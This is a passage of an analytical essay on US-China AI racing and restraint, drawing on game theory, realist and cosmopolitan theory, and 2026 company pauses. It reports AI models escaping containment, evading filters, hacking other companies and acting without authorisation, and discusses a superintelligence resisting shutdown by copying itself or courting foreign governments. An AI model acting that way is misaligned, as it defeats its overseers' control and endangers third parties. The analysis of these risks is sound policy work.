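Suppose that a joint slowdown in AI would be worth 6 to the United States and 8 to China, and that k is the weight each government gives to the gap between their gains. The gap is 2, so Washington values the deal at 6 − 2k. If k is 1, that comes to 4, and Washington signs. Once k exceeds 3, the value is negative, and Washington refuses a deal that would have made it better off. The same gap makes the deal more attractive to Beijing, which values it at 8 + 2k.

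One remedy is to divide the gains differently. If China gave up 1 unit to the United States, each would get 7, and k would no longer matter. But an even split is hard to design for AI. If both countries stop, the leader keeps its advantage, and if only the leader slows down, as Amodei proposed for American companies, the follower catches up. The country that does better could compensate the other with chips or access to models, but a government worried about its rival's power least wants to hand those over.

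Lieshout (1992) points out in *Neo-institutional realism* that the formula also leaves out what will happen if there is no deal. A state may hate to see an ally gain far more from an alliance than it does, but it will join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. Suppose that without a slowdown both countries would lose 10 because their AI systems escaped control. Washington would then prefer the deal as long as 6 − 2k is more than −10, so it would refuse only if k exceeded 8, rather than 3. A shared danger can therefore outweigh strong concern about the other side's gains. But Washington has to believe in the danger, and a government that expects to win the race will put a much higher value on having no deal.

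Two other critics asked when relative gains matter. Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), agreed that they hinder cooperation when there are only two competitors. With more competitors their effect is much weaker, since two states that make a deal can both gain ground on everybody else. This offers little reassurance about AI, where two countries are well ahead. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the situation, before they are taken into account, is not a prisoner's dilemma like Orland and Pell's, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. A state does not do better by building an AI system that would destroy it, so that case is not a prisoner's dilemma of this kind.

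Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states' concern about relative gains comes from their circumstances and is not a fixed preference. States worry about a rival gaining more than they do when the rival could use that advantage against them by force. If war would be too destructive to be worthwhile, they can care more about their own gains. Nuclear weapons should therefore limit concern about relative gains between the United States and China. If their leaders come to think that AI could defeat those weapons, that concern will grow, and deals that were once acceptable will fail.

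Grieco was not persuaded. In a 1993 exchange with Snidal and Powell, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, he accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and said that Powell's model was useful but missed other reasons for caring about the gap. A later essay, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), adds that the simple games used to show that cooperation is worthwhile in the long run do not justify dismissing worries about relative gains. Nobody has measured k for AI, and it probably differs between a deal on hospital software and a deal on military models.

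### Leaders and the people behind them

The argument so far treats each state as a single actor with a single aim. Waltz defended this simplification by comparing his theory to economics, which can explain a market without explaining how each firm is run. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* (2025), counts the omission of domestic politics among the school's flaws. Including domestic politics does not necessarily make restraint easier. Leaders answer to their own citizens, who bear the burden of restraint, while many of the people it protects live elsewhere and have no representation, as Quay has none in Orland's parliament.

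In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at one level and with their own legislatures, parties and interest groups at the other. Each leader has what Putnam called a win-set, the range of agreements those domestic groups would accept, and a treaty is possible only where the win-sets overlap. Suppose Orland offers chips to Pell in return for a slowdown. Pell's leader needs at least 300,000 chips a year. Orland's president would sell up to 500,000, but its parliament will approve no more than 200,000. The two leaders could agree on 400,000, but Orland's parliament would reject the treaty.

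This is especially hard for American presidents, because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles even though Woodrow Wilson had negotiated it in person. A rival may therefore doubt an American promise even when it trusts the president. Xi has no independent legislature to satisfy, so he can accept a wider range of deals. By Putnam's logic, that also weakens his bargaining position, since he cannot plausibly claim that his parliament would reject a deal.

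In *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative Gains and the Dynamics of International Negotiation"), Ichirō Ebina (2022) combined this kind of game with Grieco's problem. In the model, each government chooses a negotiator and can renegotiate many times. The governments can reach an outcome that neither could improve on without hurting the other, however much they care about relative gains. But if they care a lot, progress is slow and they have little incentive to keep renegotiating. Slow progress is a bigger drawback in AI than in most subjects, because an agreement may be out of date before the next round of talks.

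Some groups also gain directly from competition. Jervis noted that peaceful states find it especially hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex makes arms desirable for their own sake. An army can cite a rival's AI to argue for a larger budget, and a ministry of industry can do the same to argue for more subsidies. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the rivalry, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

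AI companies make similar arguments. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that AI rules would help China gain superiority. The historian Niall Ferguson reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that the committee raised more than $125 million in a year. Trump used similar reasoning in May 2026 when he postponed an executive order that would have set up a voluntary government review of advanced models. "We're leading everybody," he told reporters, and he didn't want to get in the way of that. In June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release.

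Voters can push governments toward restraint. Ferguson cites a poll in which 76% of Americans, including almost 80% of Trump's voters, thought AI needed regulation. In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion. Jervis would expect this to help, because urgent needs at home make an arms race more expensive and a state readier to act as though it were safe. But somebody who wants rules for chatbots, or no data centre next door, may still oppose a treaty with China. Such voters widen the range of international agreements that could win approval in America only if a leader can connect their worries to an agreement abroad.

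### Rivalry as something states make

Alexander Wendt rejected the realists' first step in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), arguing that self-help does not follow from anarchy. Two states that met for the first time would have no reason to assume the worst. They would make gestures, interpret each other's responses and gradually learn to be enemies, rivals or friends. What they learned would then shape how each saw its interests. As an example, Wendt later noted that 500 British nuclear weapons frighten Americans less than five North Korean ones.

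The 1930s offer some support for the view that anarchy, the lack of any authority above states, does not by itself make them fear each other's power. Jervis notes that after Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other acquired more arms. AI offers some support too. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 together, and Britain does not treat America's lead in AI as a threat to its survival, though China might. Anarchy is the same in America's relationships with Britain and China, so something else must explain the difference.

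If states create their rivalries, they can also end them. Wendt's main example was Mikhail Gorbachev, who tried to change the Soviet Union's relations with the West by questioning his own country's assumptions and making concessions that the West would find hard to dismiss. A comparable step in AI would have to involve a visible sacrifice, because AI's civilian uses make it easy for a state to fake peaceful intentions, both in what it says and in the data centres it builds.

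Realists answer that friendly intentions can change and that a state that misjudges them may not get a second chance. Wendt admitted that hostile relationships are hard to change once both sides have learned to expect hostility, since each keeps giving the other new evidence of it. Gorbachev also had years to convince the West. If Aschenbrenner is right about the speed of an intelligence explosion, Washington and Beijing would have to start convincing each other well before one began.

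## The case for restraint out of self-interest

Wendt's way out of rivalry requires governments to change how they see each other. Another argument for restraint relies only on self-interest. An American superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten Americans as well as Chinese people, so even an American government that cared only about Americans would have a reason not to rush, and China's government has the same reason. Rendall and colleagues write that both countries have "a vital interest" in averting a race to superintelligence, without asking either to sacrifice anything for foreigners.

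### Three ways to lose

The first part of the "triple risk" in the title of their paper is that the United States could lose the race. If American racing drew China in and China then won, the United States would have helped bring about the outcome it feared.

Racing may also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues think complacency offers some protection, because leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not start a war over it. (The same attitude makes them careless about losing control.) That protection could disappear in an intelligence explosion, once a rival's progress became obvious. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war, and its leaders might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

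Earlier arms races carried both of these risks, but the risk of losing control of the technology is new. Racing increases that risk because a developer can build a powerful system faster by ignoring safety. Competition also draws time, money and researchers away from safety work, and secrecy makes it harder for the two countries to study the problem together.

Even careful developers can disagree about whether a system is safe, and then the least cautious one decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten teams could each release a dangerous system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one team releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed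 safety concerns.

Rendall and colleagues argue that people may be unable to switch off a dangerous superintelligence, because almost any goal would give it a reason to prevent this, and it could copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. International rivalry would give it another option. They quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and offer to help them dominate the world.

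Fearon, who doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear state, also doubts that anyone can usefully define something people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. Their reply shows that a strange danger can be real, but not that this one is probable, and they do not claim to know that it is. They quote Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to humanity's existence or that it poses none. So the argument for restraint has to work for governments that think disaster is possible but unlikely.

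### How much danger is enough

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both keep quiet than if both inform. In any prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had.

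The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if every hunter stays at his post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. A share of the stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter will stay if he is sure of the others and go after a hare if he doubts them. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, because no hunter would gain by changing his choice alone.

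Trust is enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to cheat even a partner it trusts completely. Whether trust would be enough for restraint in an AI race therefore depends on which of the two the race resembles.

Suppose that Orland and Pell, the invented countries from the start of this report, can each race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4. With no risk of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Orland does better by racing whether Pell holds back (10 rather than 6) or races (4 rather than 0). The same is true of Pell, so both race and each gets 4 when it could have had 6.

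Now add a disaster that leaves both countries with −100 in place of whatever they would have had. Its probability is p if one country races and q if both do. When Pell holds back, Orland can expect, on average, to get this from racing:

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

Holding back is worth 6 and racing is worth 10 − 110p, so racing is the worse choice when p is more than 4/110, or about 3.6 percent. Above that level, neither country wants to abandon mutual restraint, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

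Holding back still has its dangers, because Pell might race anyway. Orland would then get 0 if all went well and −100 if it did not, an average of −100p. By joining the race it could expect:

4(1 − q) − 100q = 4 − 104q

So Orland should join the race unless q is more than (4 + 100p)/104. If p is 10 percent, the threshold is about 13.5 percent. It is so high because Pell's racing already exposes Orland to most of the danger. Racing stops being worthwhile for Orland only if it adds more than about 3.5 percentage points to the risk.

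The table gives the average results, first for Orland and then for Pell, without any danger and with p at 10 percent and q at 12 percent:

| Who races | No danger | p = 10%, q = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Orland only | 10, 0 | −1, −10 |
| Pell only | 0, 10 | −10, −1 |
| Both | 4, 4 | −8.5, −8.5 |

The last column is a stag hunt, in which each country wants to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Both outcomes are stable, and mutual restraint is far better for both countries, but two governments that expect the worst of each other will still race and end up with −8.5. If q were 15 percent, each would do better to hold back whatever the other did, and they would not need a treaty.

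The 3.6 percent threshold is based on invented payoffs, so it is not an estimate of how dangerous AI would have to be. But the threshold will be low whenever disaster is much worse than victory is good, so a government can prefer mutual restraint even if it thinks loss of control is unlikely.

### What governments would have to believe

Real governments do not know p or q, so they act on estimates. Suppose Orland's leaders think p is 10 percent and q is 12 percent, while Pell's think both are about 1 percent. Pell expects 8.9 from racing alone and 6 from holding back, so it will race. Orland can predict this, and its best reply is to race as well. One sceptical government is therefore enough to make both race, even if the danger is real and would kill the sceptics too.

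Even if both governments believe in the danger, each has to judge how likely the other is to hold back. With p at 10 percent and q at 12 percent, Orland should hold back if it sees at least an 18 percent chance that Pell will. If Orland thinks the danger is half as great, with p at 5 percent and q at 6 percent, it needs to be at least 65 percent sure that Pell will hold back. A government that fears AI more can therefore hold back with less trust in its rival.

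Fear of the rival pushes against restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, on this point. In the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that defeat was worse than the risk of nuclear war. The paper warns that officials who think this way about AI might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

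Orland and Pell's game shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose Orland's leaders think being left behind is half as bad as disaster, so they score it −50 instead of 0. With p still at 10 percent, they will now join a race that Pell has started unless q is more than 57 percent. With q at 12 percent, they need to be 87 percent sure that Pell will hold back before they do the same, up from 18 percent. Mutual restraint is as good for them as before and cheating gains them nothing new, so the change comes entirely from their greater fear of being cheated.

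This helps explain how Aschenbrenner can take loss of control seriously and still want America to race. It also suggests that an agreement could both limit development and make losing less frightening, by guaranteeing the country that came second a share of the benefits and some protection from the winner. Relative gains would complicate any such bargain, because a government that cares about them will mind the gap between the payoffs of 10 and 0 as well as the 0 itself.

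### How rivals cut corners

Orland and Pell can only race or not race. Real developers also choose how careful to be as they race, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a level of skill and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Teams also differ in enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 would be as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to do so itself, while a team with an enmity of 1 would find a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

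When two teams know each other's skill, the leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to drop its own precautions and overtake. That gives a simple rule:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.2, the chance of disaster falls to zero, even though the lead hasn't changed.

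In *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams also add to the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that learns its rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. This result covers only information about capabilities, so the United States and China may still benefit from other kinds of openness. Hunters in a stag hunt, for instance, need to know whether the others are still at their posts.

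In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked when a state will use a new technology before it has learned how to limit the risks. A country that is behind will usually wait until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. The danger comes from a capable country that is behind a bitter rival, because it may be willing to take the risk.

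In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader cuts corners because a rival is close behind, while the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* does so because it is desperate not to lose. In both models, less hostility means less risk even if nobody's technology changes. China is months behind and very capable, so its relations with the United States ought to matter a good deal. American chip controls could make China both less capable and more hostile. Lower capability would reduce the risk of a gamble, but greater hostility would increase it, and the models alone don't show which effect is larger.

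A related model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that neither side would want to break. The country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of being first are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. A country that has nearly caught up would rather try to win, and a leader that is very far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries. It is unclear whether a gap of a few months in AI leaves room for such a bargain, and the answer could change with the next AI model.

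### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that did not believe humans could lose control of AI might still hold back if it expected a rival to wreck its project. This is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

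Under MAIM, a state that tried to control superintelligence alone would have to expect sabotage. Its rivals might begin by spying on the project, and could then secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Katzke and Futerman treated the likelihood of such an attack as a reason for a country not to race. MAIM would turn that risk into a standing threat that keeps every country from trying to gain sole control.

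The threat could deter racing even if it were not certain to succeed. In the danger-free version of Orland and Pell's game, racing alone is worth 10. If Pell has a probability d of stopping Orland's project and leaving it with nothing, racing alone is worth 10(1 − d), which is less than the 6 from mutual restraint once d is above 40 percent. Mutual restraint is then stable even between two governments that think superintelligence is perfectly safe.

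Rendall and colleagues point to several critics. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to identify what would have to change for the threat of sabotage to meet the conditions for deterrence. Part of the difficulty is knowing when to act, because a data centre may look much the same the week before an intelligence explosion as the week after, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A government that waited for proof might act too late, but acting on suspicion might mean attacking an ordinary commercial project.

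Sabotage might also only delay a developer that kept copies of its model and had other data centres. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and a nuclear power's leaders may not believe a threat to bomb its data centres. If they do believe it, a false alarm could start a war. In that case, MAIM would reduce one of the three risks by increasing another. It also would not help against a state that advanced slowly enough to avoid an attack but was careless about safety.

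### What the United States could do alone

Rendall and colleagues give the United States milder advice. They say it should work on making AI safe, both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race. They want it to begin by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

Some who argue for restraint also want countries to share what they learn about controlling AI. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so a country that finds a way to keep AI under control has a selfish reason to share it. The United States did something like this in the Cold War, when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing might also persuade the rival that the country does not want a race.

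Safer technology can weaken the case for restraint and still leave everyone far better off. In the invented game, if safety research cut p from 10 percent to 1 percent, racing alone would again benefit the country that did it, and Orland and Pell would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. But a race with a 1 percent chance of disaster is worth about 3 to each of them, compared with −8.5 for the race in the table.

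Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about limits on AI itself. They report proposals for a worldwide moratorium and for an international agency or monopoly, but these depend on each party being able to check that the others are keeping the agreement. In the long run, better algorithms may also let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Collaborative safety research might succeed even if all of these proposals failed. It would not stop a government determined to race, but it might help the winner control what it had built.

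### Companies in the same position

American AI companies face a similar problem among themselves. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The employees wanted the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools for controlling how fast AI advances as AI systems take over more of its development. They mainly worried that AI systems could design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026).

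The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* names AI company leaders among the signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By 4 August more than 1,300 people had signed, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (2026), from the office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that pacing AI as it became more capable was "in everyone's interest".

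Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma". For executives who think mainly about market share, it probably is. But Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate to survive. Someone who believes that would rather hold back if everyone else does, which makes the situation a stag hunt. Tools that let each company see whether the others have slowed down could then be enough to solve it. If a company doubts the danger, the tools would have to be combined with penalties.

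In 2026, OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its competitors. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons. The first was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into other companies' systems. The second was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring alone needed about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it tracked.

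The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training and testing of its most capable models and decided not to resume training the one that had escaped.

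At the end of the month OpenAI also delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Training resumed in October without internet access for the most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

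These pauses count as restraint, because OpenAI could have carried on. They also fit the argument from self-interest well. The company had learned that its systems were more dangerous than it had thought, and it stood to suffer from the next incident whatever its competitors did. But the pauses were short. Liu Xiaojie (2026) reports in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes") that Altman said in August that the first one would affect later releases and that a new model was still coming soon. A company can accept a two-week delay more easily than a state can accept losing a lead that it thinks will decide its future.

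Liu also reports that some Chinese internet users suspect a laboratory could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders cannot easily tell a real safety concern from an excuse. OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Its revenue had risen 18 percent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic was earning more. If OpenAI had made its decision because of these pressures, one would expect it to have kept training. Even if the suspicion is wrong, competitors who cannot tell why a laboratory paused have little reason to do the same.

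Anthropic did not copy the August pause. It said developers that followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report would not need one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may have been right, but a company that only wanted to get ahead could have said the same. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that getting them to agree might be difficult.

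Such an agreement could also be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals to limit output together. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has already helped trigger an antitrust suit. In a statement from Scott Wiener's office, three state lawmakers have asked the companies for a pacing agreement that outsiders would verify. If the companies signed one and it survived in court, it could end the race among American laboratories. But Chinese laboratories would not be party to it, and American officials already fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead.

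## The case that humanity comes first

Self-interest gives a government no reason to hold back when restraint would help everyone else but leave its own country worse off. Some people think it should anyway. One of the best-known appeals for such restraint came from scientists who feared the hydrogen bomb.

### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war in a BBC talk on 23 December 1954. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought the next step should be an authoritative statement of scientific opinion. He released that statement, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, on 9 July 1955, signed by Albert Einstein and nine other scientists. The signatories asked readers to think of themselves as members of one species. They wrote as human beings, "not as members of this or that nation, continent or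 creed", and tried to avoid any word that would appeal more to one side of the Cold War than the other.

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto said that a war with hydrogen bombs could end the human race, though not that it certainly would. The experts it relied on thought this possible, and nobody could rule it out. It therefore argued that people should ask how to prevent such a war rather than how their own side could win it.

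Much of this is an argument from self-interest. "All, equally, are in peril," the signatories wrote, and they complained that "mankind" sounds vague to people, who do not realise that they and their grandchildren are in danger. But in their closing appeal, "Remember your humanity, and forget the rest", they went beyond prudence and asked people to set their loyalties aside when deciding what to do. Mikhail Gorbachev later asked the same when he spoke of universal human values.

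The manifesto warned that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty", and two signatories added reservations to protect individual countries. The physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie specified that everyone would have to agree to these limits and that they must serve everyone's interests. The geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that any disarmament be balanced, so even this appeal did not ask one side to disarm alone.

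### The cosmopolitan argument

The manifesto takes it for granted that humanity matters more than any nation. Cosmopolitanism, the view that every person has equal moral claims whatever their nationality, offers a reason. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge are two of its leading defenders, and one of their critics, the British philosopher David Miller, sets out their reasoning fairly. In the version that Miller (2005), in *Against Global Egalitarianism*, discusses, extended here to what governments owe, it has four steps:

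1. Individual people are what ultimately matters, rather than states or nations, and they all matter equally.
2. Nobody chooses where to be born. Pogge calls nationality "just one further deep contingency", like race, gender or social class.
3. A feature that people did not choose cannot justify giving their interests less weight.
4. Governments make decisions that affect people in other countries, so they must give those people's interests the same weight as their own citizens'.

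Beitz and Pogge wrote mainly about poverty, but the argument applies just as well to danger. If Orland publishes a model that criminals use to attack hospitals, a patient who dies in Quay counts as much as one who dies in Orland. The argument does not require a world government. Beitz treats how the world should be organised politically as a separate question, and thinks cosmopolitanism is compatible with a world of states.

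Miller accepts the first step but denies that it leads to the last, because how much people matter does not determine who must do what for them. Suppose a child goes missing. This is equally bad whoever the child is, and the police should search equally hard. But if the child is mine, I have an overwhelming reason to spend all my time searching, while if she comes from a distant town, I may only have to tell the police what I know. Nearly everyone accepts this, and it does not imply that the distant child matters less.

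Miller also thinks the claim that nationality is "morally arbitrary" confuses two ideas. It may mean that people are not responsible for their nationality, which is usually true, or that nationality should not affect how anyone treats them, which is what the cosmopolitan has to prove. The second does not follow from the first. Nobody is responsible for being born with a disability, yet almost everyone thinks disabled people should receive extra help.

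A cosmopolitan can reply that extra help for disabled people reduces a disadvantage they did not choose, while favouring compatriots adds to the disadvantages of people born elsewhere. The objection would then be to unchosen disadvantage, not to all unequal treatment. Nils Holtug also defended the argument from arbitrariness in *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011). Miller answered in *On nationality and global equality* that calling nationality arbitrary assumes what needs to be proved. Pointing out that birthplace is a matter of luck does not settle the dispute, because the two sides still disagree about whether being fellow citizens creates duties, as being a parent does.

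Miller defends compatriot partiality, the view that people or governments may, or must, give more weight to fellow citizens than to foreigners. He bases it on the ties between members of a nation. Most people identify strongly with their nation, whether or not they also identify with humanity. Nations also make most of the important political decisions, and their members insure one another against illness, disability and unemployment.

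Miller still thinks every country must respect basic human rights everywhere, avoid exploiting vulnerable communities, and give all communities the chance to govern themselves. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005), he treats the duty not to violate people's basic rights as equally strict towards foreigners and citizens, and allows partiality mainly in deciding whom to help. Similarly, in the missing child example, a father may look for his own daughter first, but he may not misdirect the police to keep them from finding somebody else's.

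### The government as trustee

A government may have a duty to favour its citizens even if they do not matter more than anyone else and have no special ties to one another. The trustee of a child's inheritance must not give the money to famine relief, even if famine victims need it more, because it is not his. He can only give his own money. On this view, a government is in the same position because its citizens' safety and wealth belong to them.

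In *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985), the American diplomat George Kennan wrote that "government is an agent, not a principal," and compared it to a lawyer acting for a client. He argued that its main duty is to protect the country's military security, the integrity of its political life and its people's well-being. In his view, a government needs no moral justification for doing this, and it should not act on the moral impulses of some of its citizens instead.

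Hans Morgenthau, one of the founders of modern realism, thought a person may say, "Let justice be done, even if the world perish." But in *Six Principles of Political Realism* (1978), an extract from his best-known book, he denied that a state may say this on behalf of the people in its care, because a statesman who did so would be sacrificing them rather than himself. A statesman must judge a policy by its likely consequences, and good intentions are no excuse. Morgenthau contrasted Neville Chamberlain, who sought peace and the happiness of all concerned but whose policies helped to make the Second World War inevitable, with Churchill, who had narrower motives but better policies.

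On this view, an American president who slowed AI down out of concern for humanity, and so let a hostile power gain a decisive advantage, would have repeated Chamberlain's mistake. The objection is serious, and it holds even if the president is right that every human life is equally valuable.

But the trustee argument restricts governments in other ways. A trustee may not rob the neighbours to increase the child's inheritance, and a lawyer may not bribe a witness, because acting for somebody does not give a person rights that the client never had. Kennan himself thought a government was immune from moral reproach only if it accepted that other countries' need for security was as legitimate as its own. Morgenthau warned nations against treating their own aims as "the moral purposes of the universe". That warning applies equally to Americans who assume that their country's victory in AI must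 be good for everybody and to the Chinese government when it presents its AI policy as a service to mankind.

Morgenthau wrote that the link between interest and the nation state is "a product of history", and that something larger might one day replace the nation state. Under the trustee argument, a government should serve the people it is responsible for, but the argument includes no reason why those people should be only its citizens.

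### Who is responsible for whom

Goodin (1988), in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, pointed out that governments may do some things to their own citizens that they may not do to foreigners. A state can conscript its citizens and take their property for public use if it compensates them. It may dam a river even though citizens downstream lose water, but not if the people downstream live in another country. The US limited the liability of nuclear power companies to $560 million, but Goodin argued that international law would not have recognised that limit for Canadian victims if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had polluted Canada. Theories of partiality have trouble explaining this difference, because if citizens simply mattered more, a government would have to be more careful about harming them than about harming foreigners.

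One explanation is that a country is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, while outsiders owe it nothing and receive nothing. But countries do not work like this. If they did, they would have no duty to people with severe disabilities who could never contribute as much as they received, and foreign workers who did contribute would be full members. Goodin thought countries were right not to work this way, at least in the case of disabled people.

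He proposed instead that special duties are "distributed general duties". Everyone has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if a hundred people jump in, more may drown, so a beach appoints a lifeguard. A hospital assigns each patient to a doctor because patients do better that way than if every doctor gave each of them a few minutes. Governments look after their own citizens for the same reason. The arrangement benefits everybody, but it works only if everybody has a competent protector. If a clerical error leaves a patient without a doctor, the whole staff becomes responsible for him.

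Goodin had refugees and poor countries in mind, but AI creates a similar gap in protection. Quay's government can run hospitals and catch burglars, but it can't protect anyone from a superintelligence that escapes from a laboratory in Orland, because it has no say over the laboratory. If partiality is justified only because every person has a government that can protect them, the justification fails for this danger, and Orland can't reply that protecting Quay's people is Quay's responsibility.

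The Israeli legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti reached a related conclusion from the law of sovereignty. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he writes that states used to resemble large estates separated by rivers or deserts, but are now more like small apartments in a crowded high-rise with two hundred families and no way out. He argues that a government should therefore be a trustee for humanity as well as for its own people.

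In a summary for an *AJIL Symposium* (2013), Benvenisti gave three reasons for this. Peoples cannot govern themselves if foreign governments make the decisions that shape their lives. All individuals have equal worth, so a government must be able to justify treating foreigners differently. And the earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes the others an explanation.

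He deliberately kept the duties he derived from this modest. A government may still give priority to its citizens, but it must take foreigners' interests into account, give a voice to the people its policies affect, and accommodate them when it loses nothing by doing so. In a catastrophe, it may also have to accept some losses. These duties hold even if other states do not do the same, although a government may consider that when it decides what to do.

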